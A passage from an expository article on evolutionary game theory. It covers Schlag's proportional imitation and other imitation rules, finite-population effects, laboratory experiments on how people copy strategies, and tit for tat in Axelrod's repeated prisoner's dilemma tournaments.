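Second, take two people who use different actions and have earned *a* and *b*. The probability that the first copies the second, minus the probability that the second copies the first, must equal

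σ(*b* − *a*),

where σ is a constant for that pair of actions, between 0 and 1/(*M* − *m*).

The gamble shows why. If the risky action paid 4 with probability 3/4, it would average 3, the same as the safe action. With a slightly higher chance of winning, it would be the better action, so an improving rule could not move people away from it on balance. With a slightly lower chance, the rule could not move people towards it. At exactly 3/4, the flows in the two directions must therefore cancel. A risky player is then 1 ahead three times as often as they are 3 behind, so a gap of 3 must have three times the effect of a gap of 1. Schlag's proof applies this argument to every combination of payoffs and shows that only proportional responses meet this condition.

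This leaves many improving rules, including never switching, with σ = 0. Schlag showed that the expected gain in each round is proportional to σ and to the square of the difference between the average payoffs of the two actions. The largest possible value, σ = 1/(*M* − *m*), is therefore best in every situation. Several rules have this σ, but proportional imitation with *r* = 1/(*M* − *m*) is the only one under which nobody copies someone who did worse. It also leads to the fewest switches and the least variable average payoff in the next round.

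People do not have to calculate probabilities to behave like this. *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* (Benaïm and Weibull, 2000) describes players who copy only if the payoff gap exceeds a random threshold, such as the cost of switching. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, doubling the gap doubles the number of people who copy, and the replicator equation follows. If everyone had the same threshold, gaps below it would have no effect.

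The rule depends on knowing the range of payoffs. Someone who wrongly thinks the range is 1 and sets *r* to 1 will always copy after seeing a gap of 1 or more. In the example with the safe 3, that person behaves as under "imitate if better". If payoffs have no upper or lower limit, the only improving rules are those with σ = 0.

### What the argument leaves out

In the prisoner's dilemma, proportional imitation lowers the average payoff of a population that starts with 50% cooperators from 2.25 to 1. This is consistent with Schlag's theorem, because his newcomers ignore that others will change their actions too. An improving rule gives each player a better reply to the current population, but the population then changes. When Schlag extends the theorem to games between two populations, he explicitly holds the opponents' actions fixed.

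A rule that fails Schlag's test can even leave everyone better off. Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, studied "imitate if better" in games where players compare single payoffs. In the stag hunt of the previous section, a stag hunter gets 5 or nothing and a hare hunter always gets 3. A stag hunter therefore does better than a hare hunter whenever they meet another stag hunter, so stag hunting spreads if more than half the population already does it:

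*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1).

The dividing line is now one half instead of 3/5, so a population that starts with 55% stag hunters ends up hunting stags instead of hares, and each player gets 5 instead of 3. In a different game, the error can go the other way. In Loginov's own example, the first strategy pays 10 or nothing and the second always pays 3. When 40% use the first strategy, it earns 4 on average but still declines, because 60% of its users get nothing. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so replacing the 10 with 1,000 would leave the dividing line at one half.

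Loginov also found that "imitate if better" keeps some of the replicator equation's properties. Strategies that earn less than another strategy against every opponent disappear, and strict Nash equilibria attract nearby populations. If a game has only two distinct payoffs, such as winning and losing, the rule gives the replicator equation exactly, apart from speed, because unequal payoffs always differ by the same amount.

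Schlag's conclusion also depends on people having little information. If they can observe two others between rounds, no rule is best in every situation, and if they know the payoffs and the whole population state, they should choose the best reply. Schlag (1994), the first version of the paper, even called the replicator dynamics the only relevant short-run process for a large population in his model. That claim is about people who follow his criterion, and experiments are needed to show whether real people do.

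### Other imitation rules

Two other rules also give the replicator equation exactly, although players need to see only one payoff. The first, based on dissatisfaction, uses the reviewer's own payoff. The reviewer picks someone at random and copies them with probability (*M* − own payoff)/(*M* − *m*). Schlag calls this proportional reviewing, and it gives the same expected gain as proportional imitation. The second, based on success, uses only the other person's payoff, and the reviewer copies them with probability (other's payoff − *m*)/(*M* − *m*). Under both rules, many players switch in each direction, but the net flow is again proportional to the payoff gap.

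A further rule is common in simulations. Under the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a similar formula in physics, a reviewer with payoff *a* copies someone with payoff *b* with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(*b* − *a*))).

The number β measures how strongly players respond to payoffs. At β = 0, a player copies the other person with probability 1/2, whatever their payoffs. As β grows, the rule approaches "imitate if better", but for any finite β a player sometimes copies someone who did worse.

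The following table gives the probabilities of copying for the safe action that pays 3 and the risky action that averages 2.4:

| Rule | Safe player copies a risky one | Risky player copies a safe one | Net effect on the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Dissatisfaction | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Copying success | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Fermi, β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
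| Fermi, β = 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.19 |
| Imitate if better | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

With the Fermi rule, the worse action starts to spread when β, which sets how strongly players respond to payoff differences, exceeds about 1.57. When β is small, the net effect is close to β/2 times the difference in average payoffs, so the replicator equation is a good approximation.

Copying only the best performer is more extreme. In a large population, someone playing the risky action has always just earned 4, so everyone who reviews their strategy chooses that action. In the stag hunt, everyone would end up hunting stags, even if only a few per cent did at the start.

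These differences shrink if players compare average payoffs. With two strategies, people then on balance always switch to the one that earns more, under every rule here, so the rest points and basins of attraction match those of the replicator equation and only the speed differs. With three or more strategies, the direction can differ too. Suppose half the population earns 5, 30% earn 4 and 20% earn nothing. The average is 3.7, so the middle strategy spreads under the replicator equation. Under "imitate if better" it shrinks, because its users are more likely to meet someone earning 5 than someone earning nothing. If payoffs never changed, the best strategy would take over in both cases. In a game, payoffs change with the population state, so the two rules can lead to different final outcomes.

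| Rule | Average payoffs, two strategies | Average payoffs, three or more | Single payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Replicator equation | Replicator equation | Replicator equation |
| Dissatisfaction | Replicator equation | Replicator equation | Replicator equation |
| Copying success | Replicator equation | Replicator equation | Replicator equation |
| Fermi | Different speed only | Can lead elsewhere | Can lead elsewhere |
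| Imitate if better | Different speed only | Can lead elsewhere | Can lead elsewhere |
| Copy only the best | Different speed only | Can lead elsewhere | Can lead elsewhere |

The textbook chapter *Agent-based models vs ODE models* lists the first three rules, each with average and with single payoffs, as six models of individual behaviour that lead to the same equation. Imitation can also include copying errors. In *Deriving the replicator mutator dynamic from conditional imitation*, a learner copies with a probability equal to the other's payoff but sometimes misreads the strategy, which gives the replicator–mutator equation from the previous section.

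*Mean Dynamics* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024), another chapter of the same textbook, tests how much the choice of rule matters. Two players get 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. In a simulation of 1,000 players, 30% start out choosing B. Under proportional imitation they all end up choosing A, because B spreads only if more than a third of the population already chooses it. If players instead revise by trying each strategy once against a random opponent and keeping the better one, they all end up choosing B. The chapter treats both rules as sensible and warns against general statements about evolution in games that rest on the replicator dynamics alone.

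People in a population may also follow different rules. According to *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, even an arbitrarily small chance of using an alternative rule can lead a population to a different equilibrium.

### Finite populations

The equation treats shares as changing smoothly, but real people switch one at a time and partly by chance. Take the earlier example, in which 20% earn 3, the rest earn 2 and *r* is 0.1, with a population of 1,000. There are about 1,000 reviews per unit of time, and in about 160 of them someone who earned 2 looks at someone who earned 3. About 16 of these reviewers copy, typically give or take 4, so the share rises by 1.6 percentage points, give or take 0.4. With a million people, the typical deviation from the predicted rise is about 0.01 points. With 100 people, it is 1.3 points, and there is a one-in-five chance that nobody switches.

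Sandholm sets out the general result, which he credits to a 1970 theorem by Kurtz. For any finite period and any margin of error, the shares in a large enough population almost certainly stay within that margin of the equation's solution throughout the period. Benaïm and Weibull show that the probability of straying by more than ε at any point falls at least as fast as e^(−*c*ε²*N*), where *N* is the population size and *c* is a positive constant. By this bound, halving the margin at the same level of confidence requires a population four times as large.

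Imitation rules that lead to the same equation can differ in how closely a finite population follows it. In the example with 1,000 people, if payoffs range from 0 to 10 and players copy out of dissatisfaction, about 128 people switch to the better strategy per unit of time and about 112 switch away from it. The expected gain is still 16, but the typical error is about 15, compared with 4 under proportional imitation. The population would need to be about 15 times as large for the equation to fit equally well.

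The equation approximates a finite population only over a limited time. If players compare single payoffs, anyone in a mixed population may abandon their strategy after a bad result, and nobody can copy a strategy that has died out. Benaïm and Weibull point out that such a population must eventually have only one strategy. In the hawk–dove game, the equation keeps a mixed population at one third Hawks for ever, but a finite population eventually becomes all Hawks or all Doves, and neither state is a Nash equilibrium.

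This may take a very long time. Benaïm and Weibull show that a population near an attracting state stays close to it for a time that grows exponentially with population size. In a city, the hawk–dove mixture may outlast any observer, but chance could end it quickly among a handful of competing firms. Occasional experiments prevent the permanent loss of a strategy, but they also cause the population to leave every basin of attraction eventually. Sandholm notes that a finite population visits every possible state repeatedly if players can always switch to any strategy.

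Luck averages out in a large population if it affects people separately, but not if a shock hits everyone using the same strategy at once, such as bad weather for all stag hunters. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2016), in *Imitation dynamics with payoff shocks*, found that with these shared shocks the population follows a random version of the equation, in which strict Nash equilibria remain stable however large the shocks are.

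### One person learning alone

In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) derived the equation without assuming imitation. They used a 1950s model by the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller, in which a person becomes more likely to repeat actions that have brought good results.

Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the person chooses strategy *i*. After choosing *i* and receiving a payoff *u*, the person raises *p*ᵢ by *u*(1 − *p*ᵢ) and cuts the probability of every other strategy by the fraction *u*. Averaging over all the strategies that the person might have chosen, the expected change in *p*ᵢ is

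*p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) − *p*ᵢ(sum of *p*ⱼ*u*ⱼ over the other strategies) = *p*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*).

Here *ū* is the person's own average payoff. The probabilities in one person's head have taken the place of shares in a population.

Suppose the person chooses the first of two strategies with probability 0.2, and the payoffs are 0.3 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The probability of the first rises to 0.44 if they choose it and falls to 0.16 if they choose the second. The expected change is 0.2 × 0.24 − 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.016, the same as in the imitation example, where the payoffs were ten times as large and the constant was 0.1.

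A single person's probabilities vary far more than this average suggests. Börgers and Sarin therefore take a limit in which rounds become more and more frequent and each changes the probabilities only slightly. Luck then averages out over many rounds, as it does over many people in a large population. Their earlier working paper gives conditions under which the learning model has this limit. Like imitators, such a learner can never take up a strategy whose probability is zero.

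A group's behaviour can follow the replicator equation even if some members have never looked at anyone else's payoffs. To tell imitation from private learning, researchers have to control what each person sees and record what they do next.

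## Laboratory tests of how people copy

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) tested whether people copy one another. They divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16. Each group was placed on a virtual four-by-four grid with its edges joined, so that everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, students made a single choice to cooperate or defect against all four. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each, two defectors earned €0.10 each, and a defector who met a cooperator earned €0.40 while the cooperator earned nothing. After every round, students saw their own choice and payoff and those of their neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same throughout, and in the other 10 they changed every round.

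For each decision in the 15 groups with fixed neighbours, Traulsen and colleagues compared the student's earnings with those of the most successful neighbour who had made the opposite choice. The more the neighbour had earned relative to the student, the more likely the student was to switch. They fitted the Fermi rule to these decisions and found β = 1.20 ± 0.25, with payoffs in euros. Under the fitted rule, a student switches about half the time if the neighbour earned the same, 65% of the time if the neighbour earned 50 cents more, and 77% of the time if the neighbour earned €1 more.

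The shares of strategies change according to the chance that the lower earner copies the higher earner, minus the chance of the reverse. The replicator equation requires this difference to be proportional to the payoff gap, and on the fitted curve it nearly is. The difference is 29 percentage points for a gap of 50 cents and 54 points for a gap of €1, so doubling the gap almost doubles it. The proportionality weakens only for the largest gaps. At €1.60, the most that two students' payoffs could differ, the difference is 74 points instead of the 93 that strict proportionality would give.

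However, defectors were more reluctant to change than cooperators. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the two groups separately and estimated that, if both choices had earned the same, cooperators would have switched 53% of the time and defectors 31%. A rule that responds only to payoffs cannot produce this bias. One possible reason is that the students knew the payoffs, so a student surrounded by cooperators could work out that defecting would earn the most without having seen anyone do it. Students also responded to how common each choice was. They were most likely to cooperate when all four neighbours had just done so, which is when defecting earns the most, though even then fewer than half cooperated.

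### Changes with nobody to copy

Students often switched even when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had, leaving no different choice to copy. In this situation, cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time (only 45 cases) and defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time (1,400 cases).

Traulsen and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, under which everyone copies whoever did best in their neighbourhood, themselves included. At first, 62% of choices matched the rule. The share that did not match, initially 38%, fell by about 4% of its value each round, to around 15% by the end. Because a random choice between two options would match the rule half the time, the researchers assumed that the share of random choices was twice the unexplained share, or 76% at the start and about 30% at the end. A simulation with this much random choice reproduced the fall in cooperation,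 which began at about 70% whether neighbours were fixed or changing.

The exploration may be partly due to this game. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the experiment, reports simulations in which random changes raised the average payoff over 25 rounds. It suggests that people would explore less in games where exploring did not raise their payoffs.

Random choice works like mutation in the replicator–mutator equation, so it moves the rest points. Suppose that in each round a share *m* of a large population chooses at random between cooperating and defecting. Everyone else looks at one random player and copies that player's strategy if it earns more on average. Defection always earns more, so the share of cooperators, *x*, changes at the rate

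*x*′ = *m*(1/2 − *x*) − (1 − *m*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The first term pulls the population towards an even split, and the second is the effect of copying. They balance at these shares:

| Players choosing at random | Cooperators at the rest point |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 2% | 1% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 76% | 42% |

At the rates of random choice that Traulsen and colleagues estimated, a sixth or more of the population would cooperate indefinitely, although cooperators always earn less. Anyone who mistook this for a rest point of the replicator equation would wrongly conclude that the two strategies earn the same. In the hawk–dove game, random choice would similarly push the share of Hawks up from one third towards one half. The level at which the population settles also shifts during an experiment if people choose at random less often as they gain experience, as these students did.

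### Comparing the equation with its rivals

Other experiments track the share of the whole group using each strategy, not who copied whom. *A comparison of learning and replicator dynamics using experimental data* (Cheung and Friedman, 1998) compares the replicator equation with belief learning, in which players predict their opponents' next choices from past ones and tend to choose a good reply. The data came from 18 sessions of 8 to 16 players each, with more than 100 runs of at least ten rounds. All the games had two strategies per player and a single equilibrium, in which players mix the two. Belief learning did slightly better when everyone belonged to one population, and much better when players from one population met only players from another.

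The narrow result for one population is unsurprising, because with two strategies the models differ mainly in speed. With two populations, the state is two numbers, and its path depends on how fast each changes relative to the other.

Two-strategy games can still test whether the equation predicts the right outcome. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, people played a hawk–dove game in continuous time for 120 seconds per period. When everyone belonged to one population, play came close to the mixed equilibrium. With two populations, each playing only against the other, play moved towards one population of Hawks and one of Doves. The replicator equation predicts both outcomes. If the first population has slightly more Hawks than the mixed equilibrium, Doves do better in the second, and as Doves spread there, Hawks do even better in the first.

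Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) studied cases between these extremes, in which people meet members of both their own group and the other one. They found ten possible patterns of attracting states in the replicator dynamics and tested them with 48 versions of the game. The results largely confirmed the theory, with some systematic deviations. Such results also support rival models, since any rule that moves each group towards its better strategy predicts much the same outcomes.

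### Rock–paper–scissors in the laboratory

Games with three strategies distinguish the models better, because the models then predict different paths as well as different speeds. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, ran 11 sessions with eight students each. Every student played against the whole group at once, in 25 paid periods of three minutes. The equilibrium was always one quarter rock, one quarter paper and half scissors, with an average payoff of 48 points. In the stable version, a win raised the payoff above that of a tie by five times as much as a loss lowered it, and in the unstable version this ratio was reversed. In some treatments the students could change their choices continuously, and in others they all chose simultaneously every nine seconds.

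The groups cycled most clearly when choices changed continuously but slowly, typically completing about ten cycles per period. When the experimenters reversed which strategy beat which, the cycles also reversed direction. The cycles were larger in the unstable game than in the stable one, as evolutionary models predict. A theory in which players go straight to the Nash equilibrium doesn't explain these patterns.

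The size of the cycles is evidence against the replicator equation. In the unstable game, the equation predicts cycles that widen until nearly everyone is playing the same strategy at any moment. Best-response dynamics, in which the population always moves toward the strategy that currently earns most, predicts smaller cycles that settle on a triangle around the equilibrium. The students' cycles were smaller than this triangle in every treatment. Cason and colleagues concluded that a noisy version of best response, in which people aim for the best reply but make mistakes, fits better.

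In the stable game, the replicator equation, best response and noisy best response all predict that the cycles die out, but the groups kept circling about 0.1 from the equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that the students were adjusting in steps too large for the continuous-time theory. Mistakes in choosing move the rest point. When students had to choose simultaneously and could not mix strategies, the average share of scissors in the stable game was 43% instead of 50%, and most of the difference went to paper.

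The cycles also raised earnings. Students in the unstable game averaged between 48.8 and 50.7 points, compared with 48 at the equilibrium. The time average of the best-response triangle gives 51.1 points and generally predicted the average shares of the three strategies better than the equilibrium did.

Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game when everyone chose simultaneously. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects two mathematical mistakes in the procedure for counting cycles, and then finds significant cycles in all the treatments with simultaneous choices.

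In this experiment, a coloured triangle on each student's screen showed what every possible mixture of strategies was currently earning. The students therefore had little reason to copy anyone, so the experiment did not test imitation. The success of noisy best response may be due as much to this display as to how people learn.

In a related experiment discussed by Cason and colleagues, Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy varied what people could see, among other things. They had 360 students play rock–paper–scissors for 100 rounds in groups of 12. A loss paid nothing, a tie paid 1 point and a win paid 1.1, 2 or 4 points, depending on the group. If everyone chose at random, an average of about 1.9 of the 12 players would have to switch strategies to produce an even split of four on each. With the lowest prize, nine of ten groups were further from an even split than chance would explain, while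 19 of the 20 groups with higher prizes were within the range expected by chance.

The Nash equilibrium is an even mixture for all three prizes, so it cannot explain why the students' behavior differed between them. The replicator equation predicts that the population moves away from this mixture when a win pays 1.1 and settles there when it pays 4. For a prize of 2, it predicts that the population circles the mixture endlessly at a fixed distance, but the students behaved much as they did with a prize of 4. Noisy best response predicts that the population settles for prizes of both 2 and 4.

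Hoffman and colleagues told students in half the groups only their own payoff and the group's average, which are the two quantities compared in the replicator equation. These students were 14 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice that had earned more than average than one that had earned less, and a larger advantage made repeating more likely. But they could not see what anyone else had chosen, so they cannot have been copying. Their behaviour is closer to the private reinforcement learning from which Börgers and Sarin derived the equation.

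### Copying choices rather than success

Recent work separately estimates how much people respond to others' choices and to others' success. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly tried to guess correctly from uncertain evidence, with the information they received varying by treatment. The fitted model gives one weight to this evidence and another to other people's choices. Participants who saw both did better than those who saw only the evidence. The task was not a strategic game, because one person's choice did not change what another earned. The estimates therefore describe the tendency to follow others but do not show how that tendency responds to payoffs in a game.

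Copying common behaviour does not give the replicator equation, because it strengthens whatever is already widespread, whatever its payoff. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that people often base decisions on others' actions rather than their payoffs, contrary to the core assumption of imitation models. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that people learn from experience which features of others' behaviour lead to rewards, and that this one mechanism can explain both copying the majority and copying the successful. If so, the imitation rule depends on what has worked for people before, and a rule estimated in one game may not apply to another.

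People may also copy less than would maximise their earnings, a pattern several research groups have found, according to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West looked for signs that people learn from their own results in 237 published public goods games, in which players choose how much to pay into a common pot that benefits the whole group. Contributions usually fall over time. They fell faster when players had more influence over their own payoffs, which makes it easier to learn from experience that contributing costs money. This is evidence that people learn from their own results, which does not require copying anyone.

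A weak response to payoffs, such as the moderate β that Traulsen and colleagues measured in their students, is not necessarily an error. In *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) let the sensitivity to payoff differences evolve in a theoretical model and found that it can settle at a finite value.

### The equation as an average

The replicator equation can be defended as a description of average behaviour, even if no individual follows it. Proportional imitators, dissatisfied players and reinforcement learners all change a strategy's share at a rate proportional to *x*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*). If these groups use roughly the same mix of strategies, their combined effect follows the same equation at a different speed. In two-strategy games, the defence can also include people who work out the best reply, because they don't move the stable rest points. The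 hawk–dove experiments are consistent with this interpretation.

Cheung and Friedman's comparison bears most directly on this defence. They found highly significant individual differences in their belief-learning model, but left them out so that both models had the same number of free parameters. The replicator equation then did nearly as well as belief learning in one population, as the defence implies, but much worse in two. In rock–paper–scissors, the cycles were too small for the replicator equation to describe even the average behaviour of eight students.

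Random exploration cannot average out, because it always pushes the strategies' shares towards equality. People who copy the majority are also a problem for replicator dynamics. *When groups attract* (2026) reports that experiments have found some learners guided by success and others by how common a strategy is. If enough people copy the majority, a strategy can have a basin of attraction that its payoffs alone would not give it.

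Even without such people, the proportions can matter. *Evolving Rules* (2025) describes a model by Juang in which random pairs play coordination games, a class that includes the stag hunt. Some players copy others and the rest choose a best reply, and the ratio of the two types determines the long-run outcome. The article also notes that people in long experiments adjust their rules over time, so the average may change while the population's strategies are still changing.

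Researchers can fit a general model that covers several learning rules instead of choosing one rule in advance. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022) study one such model, experience-weighted attraction, which reduces to best response, reinforcement learning or a form of the replicator dynamics at particular parameter values. Estimating those parameters from players' choices shows how closely a group follows the replicator equation.

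## Cooperation and defection in repeated games

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, imitation drives out cooperation because a defector always earns more than a cooperator. But if the same two people keep meeting, each can make cooperation depend on what the other has done. Under tit for tat, the best-known rule of this kind, a player cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move.

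A strategy is now a complete rule for choosing moves throughout a relationship. The model has two time scales, one for play within a relationship and one for imitation. Two people play repeated rounds, and their strategies determine the sequence of moves. People then compare their payoffs from these relationships and sometimes copy someone else's strategy. The replicator equation stays the same, but its payoffs are now averages over whole relationships.

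For cooperation to last, the players must not know which round is the last. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) points out that nobody has a reason to cooperate in a known last round, since there is no future to influence. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The usual model avoids the problem by assuming that after each round the pair meets again with a continuation probability δ, so a relationship lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

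### When tit for tat spreads

Keep the payoffs of the one-shot game and call them *T* = 5 (defecting against a cooperator), *R* = 3 (mutual cooperation), *P* = 1 (mutual defection) and *S* = 0 (cooperating with a defector). Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round. Someone who always defects gets 5 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and 1 in every later round, while the tit-for-tat player gets 0 and then 1. The first round makes up a fraction 1 − δ of the expected length of a relationship, so the expected payoffs per round are:

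| | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat earns** | *R* = 3 | (1 − δ)*S* + δ*P* = δ |
| **Always defect earns** | (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P* = 5 − 4δ | *P* = 1 |

Let *p* be the share of the population using tit for tat. Subtracting one strategy's average payoff from the other's shows that tit for tat earns more when

*p*[*R* − (1 − δ)*T* − δ*P*] > (1 − *p*)(1 − δ)(*P* − *S*).

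The left side is the advantage of tit for tat in meetings with tit-for-tat players, and the right side is its loss from cooperating once with each defector. The two are equal at

*p*\* = (1 − δ)(*P* − *S*) / [(1 − δ)(*P* − *S*) + *R* − (1 − δ)*T* − δ*P*],

which for these payoffs is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| Continuation probability δ | Average number of rounds | Share above which tit for tat spreads |
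|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% |

At δ = 0.75, for example, a tit-for-tat player expects a total of 12 against another tit-for-tat player and 3 against a defector. A defector expects 8 against a tit-for-tat player and 4 against another defector. If 20% of the population use tit for tat, both strategies earn 4.8 per relationship. Tit for tat takes over if its share starts above 20%, and defection takes over if it starts below. The outcome of the stag hunt depends on the starting share of stag hunters in a similar way. At δ = 0.5, no mixed population moves towards tit for tat.

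The threshold *p*\* applies only when these are the only two strategies. Axelrod also considered a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating. Against tit for tat, this player gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which averages 5/(1 + δ) per round. At δ = 0.6 that is 3.125, more than the 3 that tit-for-tat players earn from each other. Always defecting earns only 2.6. Axelrod showed that if neither always defecting nor alternating does better than tit for tat in a population that uses it, no other strategy does. With these payoffs, that requires δ to be at least 2/3.

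A few tit-for-tat players among defectors start far below the threshold and would lose ground if they met others at random. Axelrod notes that this can change if they meet one another more often. Suppose they are so few that defectors hardly ever meet them and earn 1, but a fraction *q* of the tit-for-tat players' relationships are with each other. The tit-for-tat players then earn 3*q* + δ(1 − *q*), which exceeds 1 when *q* is above (1 − δ)/(3 − δ). This threshold is 11% at δ = 0.75 and 5% at δ = 0.9, so a small group of tit-for-tat players can spread even if only a modest share of their relationships are with each other.

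### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod's evidence for tit for tat came from computer tournaments. He asked game theorists for programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and matched all 14 entries with each other and with a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, was the simplest entry and had the highest average score. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 62 entries from six countries, and tit for tat won again.

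He then turned the second tournament into a model of a population. Each entry started with the same share, and its number of copies in the next generation was proportional to its score against the current mixture. In the notation of the replicator equation,

new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ*u*ᵢ/*ū*.

The change in the share is *x*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*)/*ū*, so this is the discrete-time replicator equation with step length 1/*ū*. Axelrod offered several interpretations, including one in which people switch strategies after seeing that another is more successful. He called the model ecological rather than evolutionary because no new rules could enter.

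By the fifth generation, the 11 lowest-ranking entries had fallen to half their initial size, which means they were scoring roughly 13% below average. By the fiftieth, the bottom third had almost disappeared. Harrington, the only entry in the top 15 that ever defected first, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker rules. It then declined as those rules died out, and was extinct by the thousandth generation. Tit for tat led throughout and was still growing faster than any other rule at the end.

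That lead depends partly on which rules were in the starting field. Rules that never defect first earn 3 per round from each other, so as the others disappear, the surviving rules earn nearly the same and their shares almost stop changing. Each rule's final share therefore depends largely on how well it did against rules that have disappeared. Axelrod stressed that no rule is best in every environment. The rule "tit for two tats", which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have beaten tit for tat in the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted it to the second, where it came 24th because some entrants had written programs to exploit forgiving rules.

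Axelrod tested the result with six tournaments that had very different mixtures of rules, and tit for tat won five and came second in the other. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the surviving program code from that second tournament 25,000 times, since some entries choose at random. Tit for tat won about 63% of the time, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The average cooperation rate was 75%, an unusually friendly environment. When each move had a 1% chance of being flipped, cooperation fell to 65% and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten.

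Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament of 272 strategies, including many that researchers had proposed since 1980. Seven of the top eight were trained by computer for the game. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th, so tit for tat finished lower. Tit for tat's original victory depended on opponents who mostly cooperated with anyone who cooperated with them, though it was not just luck.

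### How defectors return

Tit for tat has a weakness once everyone uses it, because a player who switches to always cooperating does just as well. All pairs cooperate in every round, so both strategies earn exactly 3 and the replicator equation leaves their shares unchanged. In a finite population, the shares still change by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. If each change is equally likely to add or remove one unconditional cooperator, and there is initially one among 99 tit-for-tat players, their number has a 1.5% chance of reaching 67 before falling to zero.

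Defectors can exploit unconditional cooperators. With these payoffs, a rare defector earns 5 − 4δ from a tit-for-tat player and 5 from an unconditional cooperator. Its average payoff exceeds 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, when the share of unconditional cooperators is above 1 − 1/(2δ), or one third at δ = 0.75.

However, the first success of defectors need not lead to their victory. As they spread, unconditional cooperators lose more than tit-for-tat players do, so tit for tat becomes more common among the remaining cooperators. The replicator equation determines which effect wins. Let *r* be the number of unconditional cooperators per tit-for-tat player, and *s* the number of defectors per tit-for-tat player. At δ = 0.75, the growth rates of these ratios are proportional to −0.75*s* and 0.25*s* − 1 + 2*r*. Dividing one equation by the other and solving gives

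*s* = 4 − 2*r* + *C*/*r*^(1/3),

where the constant *C* depends on the starting state. If a few defectors enter when *r* is below 2, *C* is negative, and *s* eventually returns to zero as *r* falls. If *r* is above 2, *C* is positive and *s* grows without limit. Defectors therefore take over only if unconditional cooperators make up more than two thirds of the population when the defectors arrive.

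Starting from an even split between the two cooperative strategies, defectors rise to about 26% of the population and then die out, leaving unconditional cooperators at 14%. For other values of δ, the share needed for a takeover is 2 − 1/δ, exactly twice the share at which defectors begin to spread:

| δ | Defectors begin to spread above | Defectors take over above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 33% unconditional cooperators | 67% |
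| 0.9 | 44% | 89% |
| 0.99 | 49% | 99% |

As δ approaches 1, the takeover disappears. This agrees with the results of Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They studied the same three strategies in a game that never ends and found that almost every starting state leads to a mixture of the two cooperative strategies, with no defectors.

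### No strategy is evolutionarily stable

Axelrod called tit for tat "collectively stable", meaning that no single newcomer earns more against tit-for-tat players than they earn against each other. This is the equilibrium condition for an ESS, but an ESS must also meet a stability condition, which decides ties. Tit for tat fails that condition because it and unconditional cooperation each earn 3 against themselves and against each other.

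The same problem affects every pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random. When everyone uses such a strategy, they follow one sequence of moves. A mutant can make the same moves and differ only in how it would respond to a move that nobody makes. The mutant earns the same as everyone else, so the stability condition fails. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) said in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that this result casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about the evolution of reciprocity.

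Always defecting is an ESS in the one-shot game, but it can be invaded in the repeated game. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe an invasion that begins with "suspicious tit for tat", a rule that defects first and then copies the other player. Among defectors it always defects and earns the same as they do, so it can spread by drift. A second rule, which cooperates in the first two rounds before copying, can then invade. It loses the first round against suspicious tit for tat, but the two cooperate from the second round on. At δ = 0.75 and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the second rule earns 2.25 per round against suspicious tit for tat and 0.56 against defectors. It earns more than the population's 1 per round once suspicious tit for tat makes up about 26% of the population, or about 10% at δ = 0.9.

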